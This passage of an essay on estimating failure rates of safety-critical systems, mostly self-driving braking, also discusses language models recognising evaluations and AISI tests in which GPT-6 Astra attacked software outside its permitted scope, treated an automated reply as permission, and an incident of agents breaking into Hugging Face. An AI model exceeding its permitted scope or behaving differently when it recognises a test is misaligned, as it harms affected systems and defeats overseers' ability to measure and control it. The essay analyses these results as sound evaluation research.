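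| Gap | Real rate higher than 0.85 per million | Real rate lower than 0.85 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 1.55, if 30% of demands are at night | 0.57, if 2% are |
| Rendering | 1.25, if glare doubles the failures at night | 0.65, if half the failures at night come from odd-looking coats |
| Judgement | 1.45, if late stops add 0.6 failures per million | 0.68, if a fifth of the collisions touch only the box |

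These errors can also cancel. If 30% of real demands are at night but the real failure rate at night is only 1.67 per million, the overall rate is 0.85 per million, the same as in the simulator. This match would be a coincidence and might not hold for the next version of the network.

Judging failure can require a simulator even when the driving is real. If the car brakes for what may have been a shadow, nobody sees what would have happened without braking, so engineers have to reconstruct it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this problem for a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. They acknowledge that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive. Their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed ones.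 If both needless interventions were wrongly classified as justified because of an error in the reconstruction, the failure count would fall from four to two.

### Accelerated testing

Rare failures take many runs to find, even in a simulator. Suppose a simulated cyclist swerves in front of the car in one demand in 10,000, the network misses 1% of swerving cyclists, and it never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is 10^-6 per demand, and to estimate that rate to within about 10%, engineers need around 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs.

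Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for this with importance weighting. Each run's weight is the probability of its scenario in ordinary simulated traffic, divided by that scenario's probability in the accelerated test. If engineers make the cyclist swerve in half of all runs, each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 cyclists swerve and the network misses about 100 of them. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10^-6, which is as precise as the earlier estimate but uses one five-thousandth as many runs.

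This works so well because the engineers knew where the failures were. Suppose the network has a second fault that causes one failure in a million ordinary encounters, which doubles the true rate to 2 × 10^-6. The accelerated test contains only 10,000 ordinary encounters, so it has about a 1% chance of revealing that fault. The estimate will usually still be 10^-6, with an apparent error of 10%.

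In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the dangerous events. The simulated vehicles around the tested car mostly drove like the traffic in recorded data. At selected moments, the network made one of them more likely to carry out a manoeuvre that could cause a crash. Most moments of driving contain no danger, so the network can't learn from them. In a preliminary experiment on provoking crashes, training failed until the researchers discarded these moments, which were 99.3% of all time steps.

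The main comparison was between ordinary and trained simulated traffic. In each test, a simulated self-driving car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, it crashed in 1.58 × 10^-7 of tests. Estimating that rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, or 1.9 × 10^8 tests. With trained traffic, the same precision took an average of 9.1 × 10^4 tests, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 3.21 × 10^-3 of these tests, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, and applying the weights recovered the ordinary rate to within the experiment's precision. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times.

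The paper claims a much larger speed-up, around 100,000 times, for tests in which a real car drove on a track among virtual vehicles. The estimate reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary testing. The figures for ordinary testing must have been calculated, because running that many tests with a real car isn't feasible.

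Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the result from ordinary simulated traffic. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving. That is reasonable for how often other drivers cut in or brake, but it does not cover glare or heavy rain. The study mainly varied the road layout and the moving objects, and the researchers say that adding weather would require more data. If the car crashes five times as often on real roads as in ordinary simulated traffic, accelerated testing will produce an estimate 2,100 times faster, but that estimate will still be, on average, one-fifth of the real crash rate.

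### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Engineers can measure the gap by running the same test twice, once in the simulator and once for real. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Applied to failure rates, it gives

estimate = simulated failure rate over all runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

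Suppose the braking function fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated encounters in heavy rain. The engineers pick 200 of these encounters at random and repeat them on a wet track. The simulated car failed in 10 of the 200 and the real car fails in 16, so the engineers add 3 percentage points to the simulated rate and estimate that the real car's failure rate is 7%.

The correction covers errors in rendering and in judging failure, but not wrong frequencies, because the method assumes the pairs and the extra simulations all come from the distribution the engineers care about.

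Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and modelled each digitally from a single photograph. Each experiment used 60 real-simulated pairs, plus hundreds or thousands of simulated trials with other objects. Real trials were scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and simulated trials only 0, 0.5 or 1. The two control programs were a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0, a general-purpose robot model trained further on seven objects.

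| Program and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 60 real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval with an average width of 0.187. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed it to 0.16. Further simulations narrow the interval less and less, because the uncertainty in the correction depends only on the paired real and simulated trials. In a check with π0, the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000 of 50,000 extra simulations.

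Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less from trial to trial than the real score does. When real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. With the three easier positions, π0 did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. This problem is extreme for a very reliable system, because nearly all its real results are the same.

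The extra simulated objects also came from an existing library instead of the set of real objects. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects without a real counterpart, but the confidence intervals are strictly valid only if the simulated and real objects come from the same distribution. No large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists.

A simulator can also rank systems well but estimate their failure rates badly. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) tests simulators built from a neural network trained to predict the next video frames. The new simulator and an earlier one, DriftWorld, each scored seven control programs. Their scores had similar correlations with the reference scores, but the average error was 0.010 for the new simulator and 0.020 for DriftWorld. The two might be equally useful to a developer choosing between programs. The reference scores came from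 a conventional simulator, so the experiment doesn't measure how far either simulator is from reality.

### Why 3,000 pairs cannot support 10^-6

Let d be the probability that the real car fails on a demand that the simulator counts as a success. The simulator either records a real failure or misses it, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Engineers can estimate the simulated failure rate more precisely by running more simulations, but they can learn about d, the probability that the car fails in reality but not in simulation, only from paired real and simulated runs of the same situation. If n independent pairs from the deployment distribution include no such mismatch, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on d of about 3/n. With 3,000 clean pairs, the bound on the real failure rate is 0.1%, even if the simulated car never fails in a trillion runs. A bound of 10^-6 takes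 about 3 million clean pairs. If the simulated car never fails in those pairs, the real car doesn't either, so the 3 million real runs would have been enough to establish the bound without a simulator.

Better statistics can't remove this limit without further assumptions. If a fault occurs only with a real camera, once in a thousand demands, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 pairs of simulated and real tests would all show no failure. The simulated results would be the same with or without the fault.

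A simulated failure rate can put an upper limit on the real one if engineers assume a limit on how much the simulator understates failures. If the real failure rate is at most five times the simulated rate for every kind of demand, a simulated rate of 10^-7 means a real rate of at most 5 × 10^-7. Engineers could check the factor of five under conditions hard enough to cause frequent failures, such as very short distances or a dirty lens. For a condition with a failure rate of 1%, a few thousand pairs of real and simulated tests would measure the ratio fairly well. The engineers would still be assuming that the ratio is no higher for rare failures, which may have different causes. If the simulated rate is zero for some kind of demand, the assumption implies that the real rate is zero too.

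The engineers could also argue that the simulator and reality can disagree only under certain conditions. If those conditions make up one demand in a thousand, 3,000 clean pairs drawn from them bound their contribution to the failure rate at 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. This takes far fewer pairs than sampling from all demands, but it requires practically perfect agreement in the other 99.9%. Random pairs can't establish that to the required precision, so the engineers would need a physical explanation of why the simulator is accurate there.

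Measuring stopping distances provides more information per trial than recording only success or failure. Suppose the simulated car always stops at least 0.5 metres short of the obstacle, and in paired tests the real and simulated stopping points differ by a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, with no average error. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the real car will overshoot the simulated stopping point by more than 0.5 metres about 3 times in 10 million. If they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has far more extreme values, it will do so about once in 600 stops. Engineers could probably tell these two distributions apart with a few thousand paired tests, but they would learn almost nothing about wet leaves that add two metres to one stop in 100,000.

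### Systems that recognise a test

A braking network may react to flaws in a simulated image without recognising that it is in a simulator, whereas a language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. AISI calls it evaluation awareness when a model recognises that it is in an evaluation and changes its behaviour as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

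If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests as tests and otherwise behaves as it would in use, recognition can change the measured failure rate by at most *a*. For a model that recognises a fifth of its tests and fails 1% of them overall, the rate without recognition could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. It would be 21% if the model passed every test it recognised but would otherwise have failed them all. The measured rate can also be too high if a model does something in a simulation that it wouldn't do in use, because it has worked out that the targets aren't real.

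It is hard to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but only when this appears in its written reasoning. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A drop in remarks about grading or monitoring could therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less.

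Some developers and testers try to make tests more realistic. AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployments, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the tool's transcripts from real deployment data. That is encouraging for common behaviours. But models that can't reliably tell the two apart may still recognise an occasional test, and the study lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

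Simulations can also start from real use. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In those simulations, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks should be closer to ordinary work than invented ones, although OpenAI's staff may not use Codex the way customers do.

Real data doesn't guarantee realistic frequencies either. For another set of tests, OpenAI selected difficult conversations from actual use, including some that its existing models had handled poorly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In September 2026, it also added to the system card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

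### What a simulated rate of 29.2% supports

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would stay within the permitted scope of a security exercise. The exercise was simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

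The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can carry out this kind of attack without being told to, and even a single valid run would show that. The result does not show how often this would happen in use. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently.

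The simulation also replaced the human supervisors. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, so the simulated rate may be too high for closely supervised work. The automated reply may be fairly realistic for an agent that works overnight with nobody to ask.

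Turning 29.2% into a rate for actual use requires at least three more pieces of information: what fraction of tasks resemble the test, how the model behaves in those tasks when they are real, and what fraction of attacks the safeguards miss. Suppose one task in 100,000 resembles the test, the model behaves as it did in the simulation, and safeguards stop 99% of the attacks. The result would be about 3 completed attacks in 100 million tasks. With the same simulated rate, a security company where one task in ten resembles the test and there are no safeguards would have about 3 completed attacks in 100 tasks.

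In AISI's earlier test with live internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol acted beyond the permitted scope in one of 35 runs, or 2.9%. This is a rough comparison for the simulated rate of 6.3%, which falls within the live test's 95% interval of about 0.1% to 15%. It is weak evidence that the simulation was accurate, because the interval is wide and the conditions differed. The live test also counted any action beyond its scope, whereas the 6.3% counts only completed attacks.

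Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. OpenAI based a test on the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra had the higher rate of the two. Both results can be correct because the tests present different situations. AISI considers past incidents useful for designing tests but says that a full assessment also requires finding failures that earlier models never showed.

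A simulated network can be easier to attack than a real one in some ways and harder in others, as a later AISI experiment shows. The institute tested whether models could take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The attack was easier than it would be against a well-defended company because the network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models easier access than intended. But the network lacked the old, poorly maintained systems that make many companies easier to attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that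 AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

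## Does the number state a frequency or a degree of belief?

Suppose the carmaker has settled the unit of exposure, the population of cases and the pattern of use, and reports that its braking function fails with probability below 10^-6 per demand. That sentence could still be a claim about the car, the test, or its writer's beliefs.

### Three readings of one sentence

If the figure is a claim about the car, it states a long-run frequency. Over a very large number of demands from the reference distribution, fewer than one in a million end in failure. A single failure doesn't refute this, even on the first day. But a car that fails on average once in a million demands has only about a one in four million chance of failing 30 or more times in 10 million demands, so that record would convince nearly anyone that the claim is false. A regulator can hold the maker to the claim by counting failures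 after the sale, although this may take years.

Read as a claim about the test, the sentence means that a system with a failure rate of 10^-6 or more would have failed this test at least 95% of the time. The maker can make this claim after 3 million independent demands without a failure. The claim remains true even if the car's real rate is 1.5 × 10^-6, in which case the car was lucky, because such a car passes the test about 1% of the time. A faulty procedure would make the claim false, and the people who ran and reported the tests would be responsible. For example, if the testers were prepared to run the whole test up to five times and report only a clean run, a car with a rate of 10^-6 would pass 23% of the time instead of 5%.

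As a claim about belief, the sentence states how strongly an assessor believes that the system will fail on the next demand. The outcome of that demand can't show that the assessor was wrong. A claim of 10^-6 is insincere if the assessor would refuse to insure the next demand for a million dollars at a premium of two dollars. It is unreasonable if it conflicts with the assessor's other beliefs or ignores evidence. One can check whether events that an assessor gives a 10% probability happen about a tenth of the time. The same check at 10^-6 would take millions of judgements, so in practice the assessor has to justify the reasoning behind the number.

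*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in our beliefs about it. A failure rate describes only uncertainty in the world, such as when the next troublesome input will arrive. A degree of belief that the system will fail on the next demand also includes doubt about the failure rate itself.

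### How 1% of doubt outweighs the other 99%

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the braking function's failure rate is 10^-6. The remaining 1% is for the possibility that something is wrong with the safety argument, perhaps because the tests left out a common kind of road, and that the rate is really 10^-2. The predictive probability, which is the credence that the next demand will fail, averages over both possibilities:

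0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-4

So the assessor can truthfully report both that the car very probably meets its requirement and that its probability of failing on the next demand is a hundred times higher than the requirement allows. That probability, 10^-4, is an average over two possibilities, a very good car and a bad one, and the assessor doesn't think either would fail at that rate.

About 99% of this predictive probability comes from the 1% doubt. If the engineers improve the network and the favoured rate falls from 10^-6 to 10^-9, the predictive probability is still about 10^-4. Reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 10^-5.

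*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the same point about safety reports on particle physics experiments. A risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the condition that its main argument is correct. Doubt about that argument matters only in proportion to the risk that remains if the argument is wrong. Some people objected that this reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it carries no risk. But dropping a pencil would almost certainly be harmless even if a proof of its safety contained a mistake. If the tests don't represent real roads, however, the failure rate could easily be 1%, as it was for the car that had never driven in snow.

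The paper also considers a reader who is 90% sure that its reasoning is flawed and that one should take published estimates at face value. For the braking function, that reader would get 0.9 × 10^-6 + 0.1 × 10^-4, or about 1.1 × 10^-5, still eleven times the published figure.

### Surviving 1,000 uses

It is tempting to treat the predictive probability as the car's failure rate and calculate the chance of 1,000 demands without a failure as

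(1 − 10^-4)^1,000 ≈ 90%

But the assessor believes that the car has one of two rates, and has to work out the chance of survival for each before averaging:

0.99 × (1 − 10^-6)^1,000 + 0.01 × (1 − 10^-2)^1,000 ≈ 98.9%

The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 1.1%, not 10%. Both calculations give an average of 0.1 failures per 1,000 demands. In the correct one, nearly all of these failures belong to the bad car, which would fail about ten times. The gap widens with the number of demands:

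| Demands | Chance of no failure, using the average rate | Chance of no failure, averaging over both rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.004% | 89.6% |

Bishop and colleagues warn against this shortcut. It always underestimates the chance of survival, which errs on the side of caution. But it also underestimates the chance of repeated failures, which is dangerous. It gives a 10^-8 chance that two given demands both fail, when the correct average is 10^-6.

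The outcomes of different demands can be independent given a car's failure rate but not independent for an assessor who doesn't know that rate. One failure is strong evidence that this is the bad car, so it raises the assessor's credence in a failure on the next demand from 0.01% to about 1%.

### The case for each reading

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the credence because it is a single probability of the event people care about, whereas a confidence bound concerns only a parameter, the failure rate. They also find the usual interpretation of confidence "rather contrived", since it refers to a set of experiments that nobody performed. Credences also let an assessor combine test results with other evidence, such as the developer's record on similar products.

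A single probability is also easier to use when the software is one part of a larger system. Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with the software-based protection system at Sizewell B. Its target was originally 10^-4 failures per demand, but the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10^-3 was sufficient, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were reasonably confident in 10^-4, they could treat 10^-3 as the true value.

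Bishop and colleagues worked out when that step is valid. If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, and says nothing more, the predictive probability is at most

x + y − xy

In the worst case, the system always fails if the assessor's doubt is justified. On that assumption, to support a predictive failure probability of 10^-3, the assessor must be 99.91% confident that the true probability is no higher than 10^-4. A predictive probability below 10^-6 would require a doubt below one in a million. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful until the assessor also has a record of failure-free operation, which the next section covers.

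Frequentists worry that such beliefs may have little support. An assessor with a doubt of 0.001% instead of 1% would put the braking function's predictive probability at 1.1 × 10^-6 instead of 10^-4, and a maker has an interest in hiring that assessor. Littlewood and Strigini share part of this worry. They say that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, which strong claims for particular ways of developing software usually lack. If an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a development method and then sees it succeed on all of the first n products, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a doubt of about 8%. Reducing the doubt to 1% would take 98 successes.

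A confidence bound can be calculated without stating a prior, but it still depends on assumptions about the testing. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 10^-3 with 99% confidence. This assumes that the testers recognised every failure and picked each test case with the same probability as in actual use. An assessor who doubts either assumption should have less than 99% confidence in the claim. A frequentist can state the assumptions as conditions, but the 99% doesn't account for the chance that they are false.

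When the assumptions hold and nobody has strong prior beliefs, the choice between Bayesian and classical methods matters little. An assessor who starts with belief spread evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1 needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the rate is below 10^-3, and the classical calculation gives 4,603. Littlewood and Strigini say that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong.

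A long-run frequency doesn't depend on an assessor's beliefs, but it is only defined under stable conditions. Schäbe, in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), interprets probabilities as limits of frequencies and considers what happens when engineers apply a hardware failure rate from the laboratory to hardware in use. A heavier load can change the rate. A surge from a railway's high-voltage supply can destroy an unprotected component at once, which makes the laboratory rate meaningless. Schäbe also holds that probability stops applying when a hacker attacks the system. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief could still assign one to the attack, though perhaps with little evidence.

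*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to people who want only "objective" probabilities in decisions about AI risk that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements. That is a good reason to use credences when a decision can't wait. But it doesn't make a credence of 10^-6 easier to justify, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions.

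### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

A proof can also produce a failure probability, but only for a mathematical description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with safety guarantees that have three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For the braking function, the model would cover the camera, the road and other drivers, and the specification might rule out collisions.

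The guarantee can use one world model or a probability distribution over many. If it uses a distribution, the failure probability averages over someone's beliefs about which model is right, so it is a degree of belief even if every step of the calculation is proved.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. Suppose the car provably never collides in the model, and ε is 10^-6 for each of the 108,000 camera frames in an hour. The formula then guarantees only about a 90% chance of driving for an hour without a collision.

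They also suggest leaving some uncertainties without probabilities. A model could allow the driver ahead to brake as hard as the vehicle permits at any moment, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe whatever that driver does. This avoids estimating how often people brake hard, but the car may have to keep a very long following distance.

One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because a plan that works nine times out of ten can be very dangerous, while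 a world model with that reliability can't support a guaranteed failure probability of 10^-6.

### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that runs before each action and blocks the action if it might be too dangerous. Their system considers many theories of the world. Each has a prior weight, which the system updates on the data to get a posterior weight. Instead of averaging the theories' predictions of harm, the check uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories:

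P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory i) among the plausible theories

To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by posterior weight. A theory counts if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If

α < δ × prior weight of the true theory

then the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at all times, even if the data are not independent.

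Suppose the two possible failure rates for the braking function, 10^-6 and 10^-2, are two theories with posterior weights of 99% and 1%. If the true theory had a prior weight of 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.005. The pessimistic theory's weight of 0.01 is above that limit, so the cautious bound is 10^-2. With the same beliefs, the most probable theory gives 10^-6 and the average is about 10^-4. Setting α to 0.02 would exclude the pessimistic theory and lower the bound to 10^-6, but the guarantee would then require the true theory to have had a prior weight above 40%.

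The 1 − δ is a frequency. The true theory's posterior weight falls below δ times its prior weight at some point in at most a fraction δ of the data sequences that theory could produce. In the example, the true theory starts with a weight of 10%, and its weight ever falls below 0.5% in at most 5% of sequences. So the guarantee combines a frequency over possible data with a prior that somebody has to supply, and checking the condition on α requires knowing how much weight that prior gave to the true theory.

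### When the true theory has no prior weight

If the prior gives the true theory no weight, α would have to be below zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example like this one. An assessor considers only two theories, that a device fails on 90% of demands or on 10%, and gives them equal weight. The device actually fails on half of its demands. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% theory by nine, and each success divides them by nine. Whenever there have been three more successes than failures, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the 10% theory. With α just below 0.005, the 90% theory then no longer counts as plausible, so the bound is 10% for a device that fails half the time. The odds keep swinging between the two theories forever, however much data the assessor collects.

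The posterior for the braking function could look stable and still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior weight moves to the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth if the data are independent and the prior gives no weight to the true theory. As calculated earlier, a divergence of 0.1 is compatible with a predicted failure rate of 10^-6 and a real one of 1.2%. The best available theory may describe ordinary driving very well but be wrong about the rare cases that matter.

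The assessor could reserve some weight for a "none of the above" theory, but that theory needs a harm probability too. If the assessor sets that probability to 1, the check blocks every action while the theory counts as plausible. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, along with the amount of computation that posterior weights require and the errors of the neural networks that would estimate them. They suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything.

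They tested the check in a small simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns, and too high a reward causes an explosion. The true theory was one of 1,024 with equal prior weight, so the theorem applies only if α is below about 0.001. With very small α, the check rejected almost all actions, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With moderate α, it did about as well as a check based on the ordinary predictive probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large α, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. These results give little reason to prefer the cautious bound, even when the prior includes the truth.

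Another problem is that a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct. If the recording fails, the theory about records fits better. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the plausible set and treating tampering with the records as a harm, so that the check can block the first attempt.

More recent work concentrates on learning world models and finding their errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It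 cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that such a simplification introduces. That error could serve as the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. But if engineers estimate ε only by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, then, as with a simulator, showing that it is below 10^-6 takes as many error-free comparisons as testing the car directly.

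## What does a record of failure-free operation prove?

Suppose the braking function has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its hourly failure rate is 0.003, but a buyer would probably rather know the chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that this chance is one half for an assessor who knows nothing else about the system.

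### Starting from ignorance

Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose failures occur at random at this constant rate. The chance of t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). Littlewood and Strigini represent ignorance by a flat prior, which gives every value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies each rate's weight by the chance that it would have produced this record, so the posterior density is

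t₀ · e^(−λt₀)

The chance of surviving t more hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this density, with λ running from zero to infinity:

∫ e^(−λt) · t₀ · e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A function that has run for a given number of hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the same number again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. Showing an even chance of surviving a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

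Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. It treats a rate between one and two failures an hour as just as likely as a rate between zero and one. A more common choice gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, but infinitely many such ranges lie close to zero, and a clean record excludes none of them. The posterior weights then add up to infinity and give no prediction.

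An assessor with real prior knowledge can reach stronger conclusions, but most of the support for them has to come from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor needs to conclude from a thousand-hour test without failures that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, that chance was already 45.8% before the test.

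### How long the tests take

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, for a single failure. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight, or about 10^-10 per hour. The times for 10^-9 per hour are a tenth as long:

| Copies on test | 10^-9 per ten-hour flight | 10^-9 per hour |
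|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 114,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11 years |

A clean record that supports the target with 95% confidence takes about three times as long. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Cars are much cheaper. If hours in different cars count as independent, a million cars each driven an hour a day reach a billion hours in under three years, but by then a million people are already using the system.

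Repairing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command and control system, where twelve times as much testing gave less than four times the mean time to failure.

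The exception is a system that receives few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 16 days. They warn that such systems usually need longer for each input, and that somebody also has to check the answers.

The best-known calculation for driverless cars is from a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million miles, without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about that far in total by June 2026, over many software versions.

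### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good reasons to expect a system to be safe, but hardly anyone can justify a complete prior over all possible failure rates. When the record contains few or no failures, the parts of the prior that the assessor made up can determine the conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend, and it uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

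Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to driverless cars. In their example, a company wants its cars to be a hundred times as safe as human drivers, with at most 1.09 × 10^-10 fatalities per mile. Before road testing, the assessor thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the company has achieved this. The assessor wants to support the much weaker claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

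The worst prior puts all its probability on two rates. It puts 0.9 on the company's goal of exactly 1.09 × 10^-10, because among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 0.1 just above the human rate of 1.09 × 10^-8, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are more likely to have a clean record than those that are far too dangerous. It puts nothing between the goal and the human rate, since cars in that range would satisfy the claim.

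The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for a credence of 95%. Each clean mile multiplies them by about e^(1.09 × 10^-8 − 1.09 × 10^-10), so the number of miles required is

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10^-8 − 1.09 × 10^-10) ≈ 69 million

This is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with a credence of 0.1 needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 0.5 needs 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. No number of failure-free miles supports a claim that the rate is below 1.09 × 10^-10, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a rate of exactly that.

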